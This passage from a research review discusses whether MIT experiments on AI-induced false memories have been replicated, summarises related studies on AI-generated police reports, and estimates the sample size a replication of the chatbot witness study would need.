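None of this work is a direct replication, in which another group repeats the experiment with new participants. None of the three MIT experiments seems to have a well-known replication or a published critique devoted to it, although a small or recent one could easily have gone unnoticed.

Other researchers have mostly built on the MIT results without testing them. For example, Zindulka and colleagues cite the photograph study as evidence that AI-edited pictures and videos can induce false memories. Such citations make the finding look more established but add no new data.

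The studies closest in subject address different questions. Zhou and colleagues also used a filmed robbery but planted no false details. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, studied errors in AI-generated police reports and safeguards that might limit their harm. Their 432 participants first read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident, so they had no visual memory of it to distort. Co-author Kimberley Wade had studied doctored photographs and videos long before generative AI.

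The finding that most needs replicating is the difference the witness study found between the generative and pre-scripted chatbots. If the true difference is as large as the published one (0.38 standard deviations), the original experiment, with 50 people per group, had only about an even chance of detecting it. A replication would need about 110 people per group for an 80% chance. It should probably have more, because effects that only just reach significance in a small study tend to be smaller in replications.
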